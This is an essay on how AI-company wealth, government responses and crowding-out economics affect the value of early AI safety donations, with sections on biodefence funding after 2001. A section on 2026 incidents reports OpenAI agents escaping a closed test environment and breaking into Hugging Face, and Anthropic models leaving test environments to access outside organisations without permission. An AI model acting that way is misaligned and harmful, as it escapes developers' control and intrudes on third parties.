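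The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In late October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same pledge at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. The pledge's value rose by about $33 billion in under four weeks without anyone giving away more shares. That increase is more than twenty times what private donors may commit to AI safety this year.

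Anthropic told investors in its filing that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that their timing and recipients are uncertain. The founders may use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction immediately and choose the charities later. The founders have little need to keep their shares for control, because each can give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still have a say in the founders' joint 50.1% vote.

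Many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. About half are in a programme that matches their donations, at up to three to one for early hires. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic says its safety research will continue in-house and names AI's effect on jobs as one possible use of the fund. Much of the fund may therefore never compete with early safety donors. The founders' pledge, the employee match and the fund all consist of Anthropic stock, so their value depends on the share price, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

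The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. It committed $25 billion to charitable causes without setting a timetable and planned to give $1 billion in 2026, according to Granted AI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*. At that pace the $25 billion would last 25 years. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of "AI resilience", its programme on problems that arise from more capable AI, and hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its life sciences grants. AI safety therefore competes with medicine and other causes for the foundation's money.

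A pledge pays for safety work only after the donor has turned shares into cash, granted the money and chosen a safety project. Most of the wealth is still in shares.

| Source | Owned or pledged | Available to spend | Granted for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn | unknown | unknown |
| Anthropic's employees | tens of billions | little before spring 2027 | unknown |
| Public Benefit Fund | about $75bn | no known timetable | unlikely to be a priority |
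| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, with $25bn committed | $1bn planned for 2026 | part of the $1bn |
| Coefficient Giving | not comparable | over $1bn in 2026 | over $1bn in 2026 |

### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, produced the best-known estimate of what this wealth could add to charity. In May Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of assets:

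- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $220 billion if OpenAI was worth $850 billion.
- The founders' pledge was worth about $90 billion, assuming that they owned 13% of an Anthropic worth $900 billion.
- Anthropic's employees had perhaps $60 billion set aside for charity. An earlier estimate had put this at $20–40 billion when the company was worth $350 billion.

The total is $370 billion. She assumed donors would want to spend 10% of it each year, which gives $37 billion a year. She considered 10% conservative because foundations usually pay out 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. If both companies doubled in value and donors were worried enough to spend 15% a year, the figure would be closer to $100 billion. She also warned that the companies could do badly, the listings could be delayed, or donors could spend more cautiously.

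Judging by the listing, the founders own less of Anthropic than she assumed, since a pledge of $112 billion implies a stake of about 9% rather than 13%. But the company is worth two thirds more than it was in May. If the employees' pool grew by the same proportion and OpenAI's stake is unchanged, the total is about $430 billion, or $43 billion a year at her rate. Adding the Public Benefit Fund raises the annual figure to about $51 billion. Olson valued OpenAI's stake at only $130 billion in October, which implies a company worth $500 billion, well below Ransohoff's figure from five months earlier.

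The spending rate is more uncertain than the assets. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate from July, Berger accepted Ransohoff's figures as rough orders of magnitude but thought the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single estimate suggests. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that giving rates among the wealthy had stayed at about 1–1.5% a year through earlier waves of new fortunes. At 1.5%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce less than $6 billion a year in giving.

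Reich also recognized that her estimate might be too low. People who expect AI to create abundance within ten or twenty years have a reason to spend before then, because there may be less need for charity afterwards. Fear of a catastrophe along the way is another reason to spend early. Belief in short timelines could therefore speed up giving even if donors' wealth didn't grow.

Ransohoff's estimate covers money for all causes, and safety will get only part of it. In the Center for Global Development's series *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, global health researchers have already proposed uses for the money, including a vaccination programme. Charities that send cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals are preparing for the same donors. The table applies two hypothetical shares for safety to Reich's rate, Ransohoff's main estimate and her high case.

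| Assets and yearly spending rate | All causes | 2% to safety | 10% to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $370bn at 1.5% | $5.6bn | $0.1bn | $0.6bn |
| $370bn at 10% | $37bn | $0.7bn | $3.7bn |
| $740bn at 15% | $111bn | $2.2bn | $11bn |

The highest figure for new safety funding is about a hundred times the lowest. Private donors already commit about $1.5 billion a year, so new funding at the low end would hardly change the value of an early donor's dollar, while funding at the high end would cut it by almost nine tenths.

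### Giving before the money arrives

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) that people who share the outlook of Anthropic's many altruistic employees should give before those employees can. He usually gives half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more.

In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000. He can give it all now, or half now and half next year. Giving the second $100,000 now raises this year's budget by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while waiting raises next year's budget by only 1%.

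That comparison assumes diminishing returns within each year, because a charity can't use next year's donations to hire people now. Under the 1/*x* rule, only the total before the deadline matters, and both plans bring that total to $11.2 million. Kaufman's assumption fits an organisation that needs a year to recruit and train staff, while the 1/*x* rule fits a purchase the charity could make equally well in either year, such as computing time.

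Coefficient Giving's experience supports Kaufman. The foundation values money received today more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to expand and hire. Private commitments to AI safety have also roughly tripled since he wrote. On his assumption, a dollar that a safety group could use in 2025 did about three times as much good as one in 2026, even though hardly any of the Anthropic money had arrived.

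People who replied to Kaufman raised several doubts. Michael Dickens noted that young, unprofitable companies often fail and that the effective altruism community had relied heavily on FTX. He also guessed that there was a 50% chance Anthropic would never list its shares. The listing has removed that last doubt, but shareholders may still not give. Nick Laing thought many would become less generous as they grew rich, since few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall. Yarrow Bouchard thought the AI industry was almost certainly in a bubble, but that even a severe fall would leave Anthropic's founders very rich.

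Vasco Grilo raised a different objection, that large funders can also see the new money coming and should already have moved spending from the well-funded years to the poorly funded ones. If they had moved enough, a dollar would do equal good in each year, and Kaufman would gain nothing by giving sooner. But Coefficient Giving still thinks early money is worth more, and it lacks the staff to make grants as fast as it would like. Giving early therefore still has some advantage for donors who can find good projects themselves.

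For a donor who accepts Kaufman's argument, the coming months matter most, because employees can start giving on a large scale in spring 2027. The argument depends on when the windfall arrives, so it holds whether transformative AI comes in 2029 or 2040. Whether the windfall is a reason to favor one of those scenarios over the other depends on how much of it donors would spend in each.

### Share prices and the speed of progress

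Donors who hold AI shares become richest if AI advances quickly, whereas a government can raise its safety budget whether progress is fast or slow. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth about 46 times its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. Investors pay that much only if they expect very fast growth. If progress stalled, the share price could fall a long way, and the donors' budgets would fall with it.

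This reverses part of the crowding argument, because the largest new source of private money may peak when transformative AI is close. But if transformative AI arrives within three years, donors may not have time to spend much of that money. Kumar Garg, who matches philanthropists with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that turning wealth into useful grants is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

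This example uses invented numbers to compare the two effects. Suppose transformative AI arrives in three years if progress is fast and in 15 years if it is slow, and that all other funders spend $2 billion a year on safety. They spend $6 billion in the fast world and $30 billion in the slow one, a resource ratio of 5. Donors with AI shares have set aside another $25 billion for safety, 5% of a $500 billion fortune. Fast progress triples that sum to $75 billion, and slow progress cuts it by 80% to $5 billion. The table gives total safety spending before transformative AI arrives.

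| | Donors spend all of it in time | Donors spend a tenth of it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | $6bn + $75bn = $81bn | $6bn + $7.5bn = $13.5bn |
| Slow progress | $30bn + $5bn = $35bn | $30bn + $0.5bn = $30.5bn |

If the donors in both worlds spend all their money in time, the fast world has more than twice as much safety money as the slow one. By the 1/*x* rule, an extra dollar then does 2.3 times as much good in the slow world, which is the opposite of the crowding argument's conclusion.

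Donors would more plausibly have time to spend everything in 15 years but only a tenth in three years. The totals are then $35 billion in the slow world and $13.5 billion in the fast one, a resource ratio of 2.6. The slow world is still more crowded, but by about half as much as it would be without the new donors.

These results assume that the donors keep their shares. If they sell now and hold the money in safer assets, they have $25 billion in either world. If they then spend a tenth of it in the fast world or all of it in the slow world, the total is $8.5 billion in the fast world and $55 billion in the slow one. The ratio rises to 6.5, so in this case the new money makes the slow world relatively more crowded.

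Without AI wealth, spending in this example is five times as high in the slow world as in the fast one, so AI wealth strengthens the crowding argument only if its donors spend more than five times as much of it in the slow world. Donors who sell their shares would spend ten times as much there, while donors who keep them would spend less there than in the fast world. If half the money is in shares and half in safer assets, the ratio of total spending falls only modestly, from five to about 4.1, but the new money reduces the value of a further dollar by about 45% in the fast world and by a third in the slow one.

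How donors manage their shares after spring 2027 will therefore affect the comparison almost as much as their generosity. Employees have an ordinary reason to diversify, since their salaries depend on the same company. The OpenAI Foundation is much more exposed because its wealth is mostly a single stake. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the Associated Press reported that he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally. This removes their private interest in the share price, but the nonprofit's budget still depends on that price if it has kept the shares.

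Funding may be most crowded in a third case, where transformative AI arrives in eight years, AI shares double in value, and donors have time to spend everything. Other funders would contribute $16 billion and the AI donors $50 billion, for a total of $66 billion. A dollar would do about half as much good as in the slow world where donors kept their shares. Forethought advises funders to concentrate on dates near 2035, but the new donors may be both rich and organised around then.

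If progress is slow, share prices could fall by much less than the example's 80%, because companies might keep earning good money from today's models. Even after an 80% fall, the Anthropic founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion, 15 times what private donors may commit to AI safety in 2026. A slump would shrink this source of money but not remove it, provided the founders still wanted to give.

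A slump could also make independent money more valuable. Safety groups that had hired staff because AI donors had promised them money would lose funding at the same time, as many did after FTX collapsed. If private safety funding grew to $5 billion a year and then fell to $2 billion, then on Kaufman's year-by-year view, a donor whose money wasn't tied to AI shares could do two and a half times as much with a dollar after the fall as before it. Saving some money for that case makes sense only for a donor who gives slow progress a substantial probability, because the reserve would be wasted if transformative AI arrived first.

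### Work that AI donors may avoid

A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price reduces the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving will commit to AI safety in 2026. Campaigns to pause AI development, strict liability laws or a damning outside audit could cause a fall of that size. Donors who hold the shares therefore have a financial reason not to fund such work, even if they intend to give all the proceeds away. Many of them also helped build the models and may sincerely believe a pause would be a mistake. David Manheim, replying to Kaufman, thought the listing probably wouldn't help people who favour a pause but could bring a lot of money to interpretability research.

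The form of the gifts could further restrict what they fund. Anthropic has ruled out political giving from the Public Benefit Fund's shares. American private foundations generally cannot pay for lobbying, and individual donors cannot deduct gifts to lobbying groups from their taxable income. A donor willing to fund political work without a tax benefit would have fewer competitors.

A financial interest in an AI company doesn't always stop a donor from funding its critics. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Berger also wants philanthropists to fund guardrails for AI. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. But Tallinn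 and Moskovitz had funded AI safety for years before their Anthropic shares became so valuable, so their giving may be a poor guide to what thousands of newly rich employees will do.

Another reply is that new donors can help critics indirectly by paying for technical research, which lets older funders move their own money to campaigns and independent audits. Suppose private donors now give $1.4 billion a year to research and $100 million to criticism and campaigns, and new donors add $1.96 billion to research but only $40 million to criticism and campaigns. By the 1/*x* rule, a dollar for research keeps 42% of its former value and a dollar for campaigns keeps 71%. If older funders then move $200 million from research to campaigns, a dollar for campaigns keeps only 29%, less than a dollar for research. An early donor who chooses this work because AI donors avoid it therefore also needs to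 know whether older foundations are moving into it.

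## Whether visible harms and warning shots bring lasting money

Donors who hold AI shares would probably have less to give if progress were slow, so the crowding-out argument relies heavily on governments. One reason governments might spend more is that a longer wait leaves time for more visible AI failures. This reasoning holds only if the failures worry the public, legislators respond with money, and the money continues until transformative AI arrives.

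An example with invented figures shows how much the last step matters. Suppose all funders together spend a flat $1 billion a year on safety, and each year there is a 20% chance that a failure leads governments to start one extra programme the following year. The programme has a 20% chance of starting in time to spend anything in a two-year world, and an 87% chance in a ten-year world. The table shows how many times more good a donor's dollar does in the two-year world than in the ten-year world, averaged over the possible starting dates using the 1/*x* rule.

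| Size of the extra programme | It lasts until transformative AI arrives | It ends after three years |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $1bn a year | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| $5bn a year | 11.7 | 8.7 |

Warning shots can more than double the advantage of the two-year world, but only if governments respond by spending far more than others already do, and keep spending.

### When disasters change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), reported that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups then often try to widen the issue or to contain it.

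Reaching the agenda is only a start. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of this research, describes a focusing event as opening a window for intense discussion and possible change, and notes that such events work differently in different fields. Lecture slides on Birkland's model, from MIT OpenCourseWare, list what makes a disaster attract more attention:

- how much the media cover it
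- how many people it kills and how much damage it does
- how large an area or population it affects
- how many people speak up about the issue
- what those people think of existing policy

Damage alone doesn't explain the results. According to the slides, several earthquakes changed policy, but only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, influenced American states' policies as much. Ideas also matter more in earthquake policy than in hurricane policy, according to the slides. A likely reason is that seismologists and engineers had worked on earthquake safety for years and could offer specific measures, such as building codes, as soon as a disaster made legislators listen.

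A warning shot in AI is therefore more likely to change policy if experts already have workable proposals. Early donors funded some of those experts. A government can also respond by reorganising itself and doing little else, which is why Birkland examined in *Lessons of Disaster* whether the bureaucratic changes after September 11 produced meaningful changes in policy.

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

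In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. A few officials had already taken bioterrorism seriously. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* recounts that President Clinton reportedly read a novel about it in 1998 and pushed for a stockpile of medical supplies. The attacks turned bioterrorism from a marginal political issue into a central one.

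The table shows federal biodefence spending. The wider series, which includes military programmes, comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) and its 2008 update, *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense*. The civilian series comes from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013). Both series leave out Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs, which received its money in a few large instalments.

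| Fiscal year | All biodefence | Civilian biodefence |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.3bn | – |
| 2002 | $5.0bn | – |
| 2003 | $5.6bn | – |
| 2004 | $6.3bn | – |
| 2005 | $7.0bn | – |
| 2006 | $6.7bn | $5.8bn |
| 2007 | $6.2bn | $5.5bn |
| 2008 | $6.5bn (estimate) | $5.5bn |
| 2009 | $6.8bn (request) | $6.0bn |
| 2010 | – | $5.7bn |
| 2011 | – | $5.7bn |
| 2012 | – | $5.6bn |
| 2013 | – | $5.9bn (estimate) |

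Spending nearly quadrupled in one year and stayed high for more than a decade, although no comparable attack followed. Civilian spending was almost the same in 2013 as in 2006, so if prices rose by 2% a year, it bought about 13% less in 2013. Despite this slow decline, this episode is the best historical evidence that a warning shot can bring lasting money.

Congress also protected part of the money in advance. In 2004 it gave BioShield $5.6 billion to cover ten years, so the funding did not need fresh approval each year. Programmes without that protection did worse. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes only a "brief surge" of laboratory spending by states and cities. According to Sell and Watson, by 2014 the proposed federal budget for state and local preparedness was 30% below its 2002 level, and the one for hospital preparedness was 46% below its 2006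 level.

Much of the money that lasted also served other purposes. The president requested $6.7 billion for civilian biodefence in 2014, including BioShield, and 88% of it was for programmes that also had other goals, such as basic research on infectious disease. Spending on programmes devoted solely to biodefence fell 29%, from $671 million in 2006 to $478 million in 2012. Programmes that benefit several groups have more defenders when the original fear fades. An AI safety budget might survive in the same way, by paying for ordinary cybersecurity or product testing, but less of it would then go to work that an early safety donor would fund.

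### Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

Biodefence money helped prepare for natural outbreaks, but other health programmes lost funding before the next disaster. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated that the United States would spend $12.9 billion on health security in fiscal 2017, almost $800 million less than the year before. It reported that many of these programmes had been cut significantly over the previous decade. Although COVID-19 would kill far more Americans three years later than bioterrorism ever had, bioterrorism received more of the 2017 money (about 13%, or $1.7 billion) than pandemic influenza and emerging diseases did (10%, or $1.3 billion).

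That comparison is a little unfair to the planners, because more than half of the money strengthened general preparedness. The government kept no official total, so these figures are the researchers' own estimates.

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress spent enormous sums on the emergency. But when the White House proposed in September 2021 to spend about $65 billion over seven to ten years preparing for future pandemics, Congress did not fund the plan. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, yet they led to a much larger biodefence budget within months. The scale of a disaster is thus a poor guide to how much governments will spend on preventing the next one. The anthrax attacks were deliberate and came weeks after September 11, when the country was ready to pay for defence. By late 2021, many voters and legislators were tired of COVID-19 and disagreed bitterly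 about how the government had handled it.

These two cases give a donor little basis for a precise forecast, but they show that a warning shot could bring a permanent rise in spending or almost none. This matters because the 1/*x* rule gives extra weight to the futures where little new money arrives.

### The AI incidents of 2026 and the response

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also left their test environments and gained access to outside organisations without permission. Legislators cited both disclosures when they founded an AI safety caucus in the House of Representatives in November (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

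The incidents have clearly raised political attention. The table separates the main responses from the money attached to them.

| Response | Date in 2026 | What it is | Money announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | late September | voluntary promises by AI companies | none |
| Super Intelligence Force | October | 120-day government study | none |
| British AI security package | October | ministers' announcement | £120m for AISI, plus other items |
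| Justice Department task force | 5 November | unit against misuse of AI | none |
| American AI Security Act | 10 November | bill before Congress | none |
| Budget for the cybersecurity agency CISA | 12 November | Senate proposal | about $2.7bn for all its work |
| House AI safety caucus | 19 November | group of legislators | none |

President Trump's main response is the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that at its first meeting the force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.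 Its charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force's findings are due around February 2027, so it could still lead to new spending.

Congress has moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a broad AI bill, and have a committee vote on it in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On 1 December, one of the bill's authors was still rewriting it and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help build their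 successors.

The November elections may speed things up. Democrats won both houses of Congress and have promised investigations, including into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres heavily influenced their choice of candidate. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs, though, and the new committees also want to investigate chip exports and government surveillance.

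None of this had brought new American money for safety testing by early November. CAISI's head resigned in the same month as the Hugging Face attack (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In August members of Congress began asking about the institute's unpublished assessments. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the institute more money, but the budget was the same in November, according to ABC News. The House bill to authorise a larger budget dates from June, before the attack, so the attack did not cause it.

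The proposed budget for CISA is much larger, but that agency defends government networks and infrastructure against every kind of cyberattack. The figure is a recommendation by Senate appropriators, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Britain's £120 million is the clearest new money for an AI safety body, but it has only been announced.

President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill less than four months after the anthrax letters. More time has passed since the Hugging Face attack, and it has not led to anything similar. It is too early to conclude that Congress has refused similar funding, because the American government is on temporary funding until 11 December. But so far the 2026 incidents look more like the many focusing events that change the agenda than the few that change budgets.

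### Whether a slow world would have fewer alarms

The crowding argument depends on failures accumulating over time, but they may accumulate with capability instead. Much of this year's political attention came before the July attack, when AI models were simply becoming more powerful. In May Anthropic showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee how its Mythos model could find flaws in software, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. On 2 June Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary government access to advanced models. If progress stalled, companies would have fewer alarming new abilities to demonstrate, and the public might get used to the old ones.

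The effect on the donor's choice could be large. In the earlier example, a lasting $5 billion programme gave the two-year world an advantage of 11.7, assuming a 20% chance each year of a warning shot that moves budgets. If warning shots come at a fifth of that rate in the ten-year world, because AI advances at a fifth of the speed, the advantage falls to 5.4, barely above the 5.0 with no warning shots.

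Even if progress were slow, however, companies would keep giving today's models more tasks, more money to handle and more access to important systems. A model that fails once in a million tasks will fail more often as people use it more. One alarm may also be enough to sustain government funding, since the biodefence budget survived for over a decade without another attack. If transformative AI is ten years away, there is therefore a reasonable chance of a serious response even if alarming events become rarer.

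Even so, more failures may not cause more alarm. Focusing events are rare by definition, and people stop treating frequent, familiar failures as news. Road deaths, for example, bring far less new spending than plane crashes. The number of incidents that can change a budget probably grows with time, but less than proportionally. The lower end of the 5.4 to 11.7 range therefore seems more likely than the upper end.

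If the incidents of 2026 increase safety budgets, the money will arrive in both worlds. An extra $5 billion a year starting now would reduce the value of a donor's dollar by five sixths in either world, leaving the two-year world's advantage unchanged at 5. An early alarm is therefore a reason for donors to doubt the value of ordinary safety grants, but not an extra reason to prioritize short timelines.

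### Whether a long wait would discredit the warnings

If transformative AI comes late, governments could also become less willing to listen, as Ord fears. He expects warnings about AI risk to lose some credibility as early as 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Officials who had spent money because of such warnings might then feel foolish, and their successors could cut safety budgets with little political backlash.

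Biodefence is a partial precedent for lasting funding, since Congress kept paying for it even though the further attacks its supporters warned of did not come. But those supporters had not said which year the attacks would happen, and the anthrax letters had already shown that the danger was real. AI safety now has some evidence of real danger too. Even someone who doubts every forecast of superintelligence can accept that OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

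How people phrase their forecasts also affects the risk. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. If nothing dramatic happened by 2030, that statement would lose little credibility, but someone who had firmly predicted a catastrophe by 2028 would be badly embarrassed. Groups that depend on public trust have a practical reason to give ranges, and donors can ask them to.

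Discredited warnings would be bad for the world but would make a remaining donor's money more valuable. If governments lost interest, the larger spenders would stay away, and a donor still giving in 2035 would face little competition. The loss of credibility could also make it harder for grantees to recruit researchers or persuade officials, so the gain would be smaller for policy work than for technical research.

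### What reactive money leaves undone

After the anthrax letters, some of the money went to the Postal Service, which had carried them. It received $587 million in fiscal 2002, nothing in the next two years, and $503 million in 2005. The government also prepared for other known weapons. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* lists federal contracts for smallpox vaccine and treatments for botulism as well as anthrax. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that less than 2% of biodefence money since 2001 had gone to stopping states and terrorists from obtaining or using biological weapons. Funding for this kind of prevention did more than double between 2007 and the request for 2009.

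The American response to the AI incidents has a similar tilt. All four House Republican bills that ExecutiveGov describes concern the Department of Homeland Security or its cybersecurity agency. They would help that agency hire AI experts, secure AI agents on government networks and investigate major cyber incidents. The board investigating those incidents would have no power to regulate. The Justice Department's task force targets foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These measures could prevent serious harm, but they mostly address attackers who use or target AI, whereas in the Hugging Face attack the AI agents themselves did something their developer had not intended.

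Other responses come closer to that problem. The new House caucus lists loss of control over advanced systems among its concerns, and the president's science advisers are studying the control of models. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency test powerful models before release, focusing on cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats. Government money could heavily crowd out a donor who funds alignment research if a government concludes from the July attack that developers can't reliably control their agents, but it will barely affect that donor if the government concludes that it needs better firewalls.

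Birkland's research suggests that groups can influence this interpretation, because they compete after an event to define the problem. Even a small influence on a large budget can move a lot of money. Federal biodefence spending had passed $40 billion by 2007, so shifting one more percentage point of it to prevention would have added over $400 million. A donor who valued only prevention would have broken even, in expectation, on a $4 million campaign with a 1% chance of securing that shift.

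Such a campaign needs experts and draft proposals before the event, because the opportunity may last only months. Early donors can pay for this preparation even if no one else sees a reason to. Alignment research for systems that don't yet exist is also unlikely to attract reactive money, since no failure can demonstrate the need for it until those systems arrive. Tests for abilities that have just caused a scandal are likely to attract such money, so a donor who funds them in the months after a warning shot is competing with officials who want to show that the government has acted.

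## What happened to early donors when larger money arrived in other fields

When a government starts funding a cause, private donors often don't behave as economists' simplest model predicts. In that model, they cut their gifts by exactly as much as the government adds, so the cause gains nothing. In climate philanthropy, the closest precedent for AI safety, foundations more than tripled their giving between 2019 and 2024 while total climate spending doubled.

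### Why public money could displace gifts dollar for dollar

Peter Warr derived the result in the early 1980s, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised it in 1986, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles recount in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (2020). Their model concerns a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. A lower risk of catastrophe is an example. Each person divides their wealth *w* between private consumption *x* and a gift to the public good. If *g* is the total that everyone contributes and *g*₋ is the part that comes from others, including the government, the donor's budget is

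*x* + *g* = *w* + *g*₋.

Only the sum on the right limits what the donor can have, so as long as they are still giving something, a dollar someone else gives to the cause is worth exactly as much to them as a dollar of their own.

Suppose two donors each have $100,000 and give $10,000 to a cause, so it receives $20,000. The government then taxes each of them $3,000 and passes the $6,000 to the cause. If both cut their gifts to $7,000, they each keep $90,000, as before, and the cause still receives $20,000. They had already chosen this outcome as the best available, so neither has a reason to give a different amount.

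The result depends on strong assumptions: the tax falls only on people who already give, it takes no more from each person than they were giving, and donors care about total funding but not about who supplied it.

The tax assumption does not hold for public AI safety money, because very few taxpayers have ever donated to the cause. Money from non-donors affects donors as a windfall would. If a cause has one donor, who would spend a share *m* of any extra wealth on it, each public dollar raises total funding by *m* and reduces the donor's gift by 1 − *m*. Someone who would spend 5 cents of an extra dollar on AI safety would therefore give 95 cents less for each public dollar, while a foundation that would spend 80 cents would give only 20 cents less.

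The economist James Andreoni argued that if people also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving, a government grant is an imperfect substitute for their own gift, so they cut back by less. A donor who funds something different from the government has no need to cut back. For example, a grant to an independent auditor doesn't become redundant when a public institute hires more testers.

Displacement can still spread between causes through donors who fund several of them. Faias and colleagues describe a case where one person gives only to cause A, another to both A and B, and a third only to B. If the government moves income from the first person to the third, the second shifts money from B to A, and both causes end up with as much money as before. Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and biosecurity, so it could respond to a large public AI safety programme by moving money to biosecurity.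 AI safety would then gain less than the amount the government announced, but the foundation's money would still do some good.

### What happened when charities won public grants

In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) measured crowding out using American tax returns from 1985 to 2002. They studied 8,062 charities that provided social services such as housing, food and help finding work. The average charity received about $787,000 a year in private donations and $905,000 in government grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

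Events such as hurricanes increase both grants and donations, so simply comparing the two can misleadingly suggest that grants attract donors. Andreoni and Payne therefore needed something that changes a charity's grants without directly changing how generous its donors are. They used the seniority of the state's members of Congress, which affects how much federal money reaches local charities. To isolate the effect of fundraising, they used changes in each charity's debts and building costs, which managers notice but donors rarely do.

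With this method, a $1,000 grant reduced private donations by $727. Almost all of that drop happened because charities spent less on fundraising once they had the grant.

| Effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change in the charity's resources |
|---|---|
| The grant itself | +$1,000 |
| Donations lost because the charity asks less | −$772 |
| Extra donations, with fundraising held constant | +$45 |
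| Fundraising costs saved | +$137 |
| Net gain | +$410 |

The $45 is a small case of crowding in. Andreoni and Payne suggest that a grant may signal quality to donors or help a charity grow enough to reach more of them. When they left out food charities, the direct effect rose to $182 per $1,000. Earlier studies, including one by Okten and Weisbrod in 2000, mostly found little crowding out, and some found crowding in. But Payne showed in 1998 that correcting for causes that affect both grants and donations, such as disasters, could raise the estimate of crowding out from zero to about 50%, so uncorrected findings of crowding in deserve some suspicion.

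The 2011 estimate is imprecise. The detailed tables show a loss of $757 rather than $727, with a standard error of $295, so the true figure could plausibly be between about $180 and $1,330. The estimated loss rose to $1,262 when Andreoni and Payne added environmental charities to the sample, and fell to $724 when they removed conservation groups. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they give little reason to apply a single percentage to every cause.

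An earlier study by the same economists supports the fundraising explanation. They followed 233 arts organisations and 534 social service organisations over 14 years. At the arts organisations, a $1,000 grant cut fundraising spending by $265, and the average grant cut it by about 52%. At the social service organisations, the reductions were $54 and about 32%.

AI safety nonprofits raise most of their money from a few foundations, so they would lose less than these charities did from a fall in mass fundraising. But foundation staff read their grantees' accounts and know when a grantee has won public money, which small donors usually don't. So although donors to these charities deliberately withdrew almost no money, donors in AI safety could withdraw more.

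### When a donor gives less and when a dollar does less

These studies measure crowding out, meaning how much donors cut their giving when larger funders arrive. But a donor deciding where to give needs to know how much less their next dollar will achieve, which is called crowding. When other donors give less, those who stay face less crowding.

For example, if private donors spend $100 million on a field, a government adds $50 million and no donor reacts, the total rises to $150 million. By the 1/*x* rule, the next private dollar then loses a third of its value. If donors withdraw $727 for every $1,000 of public money, the total rises to only about $114 million and the next dollar loses 12% of its value. If they withdraw the full amount, as in Warr's model, the total stays at $100 million and the next dollar keeps its full value.

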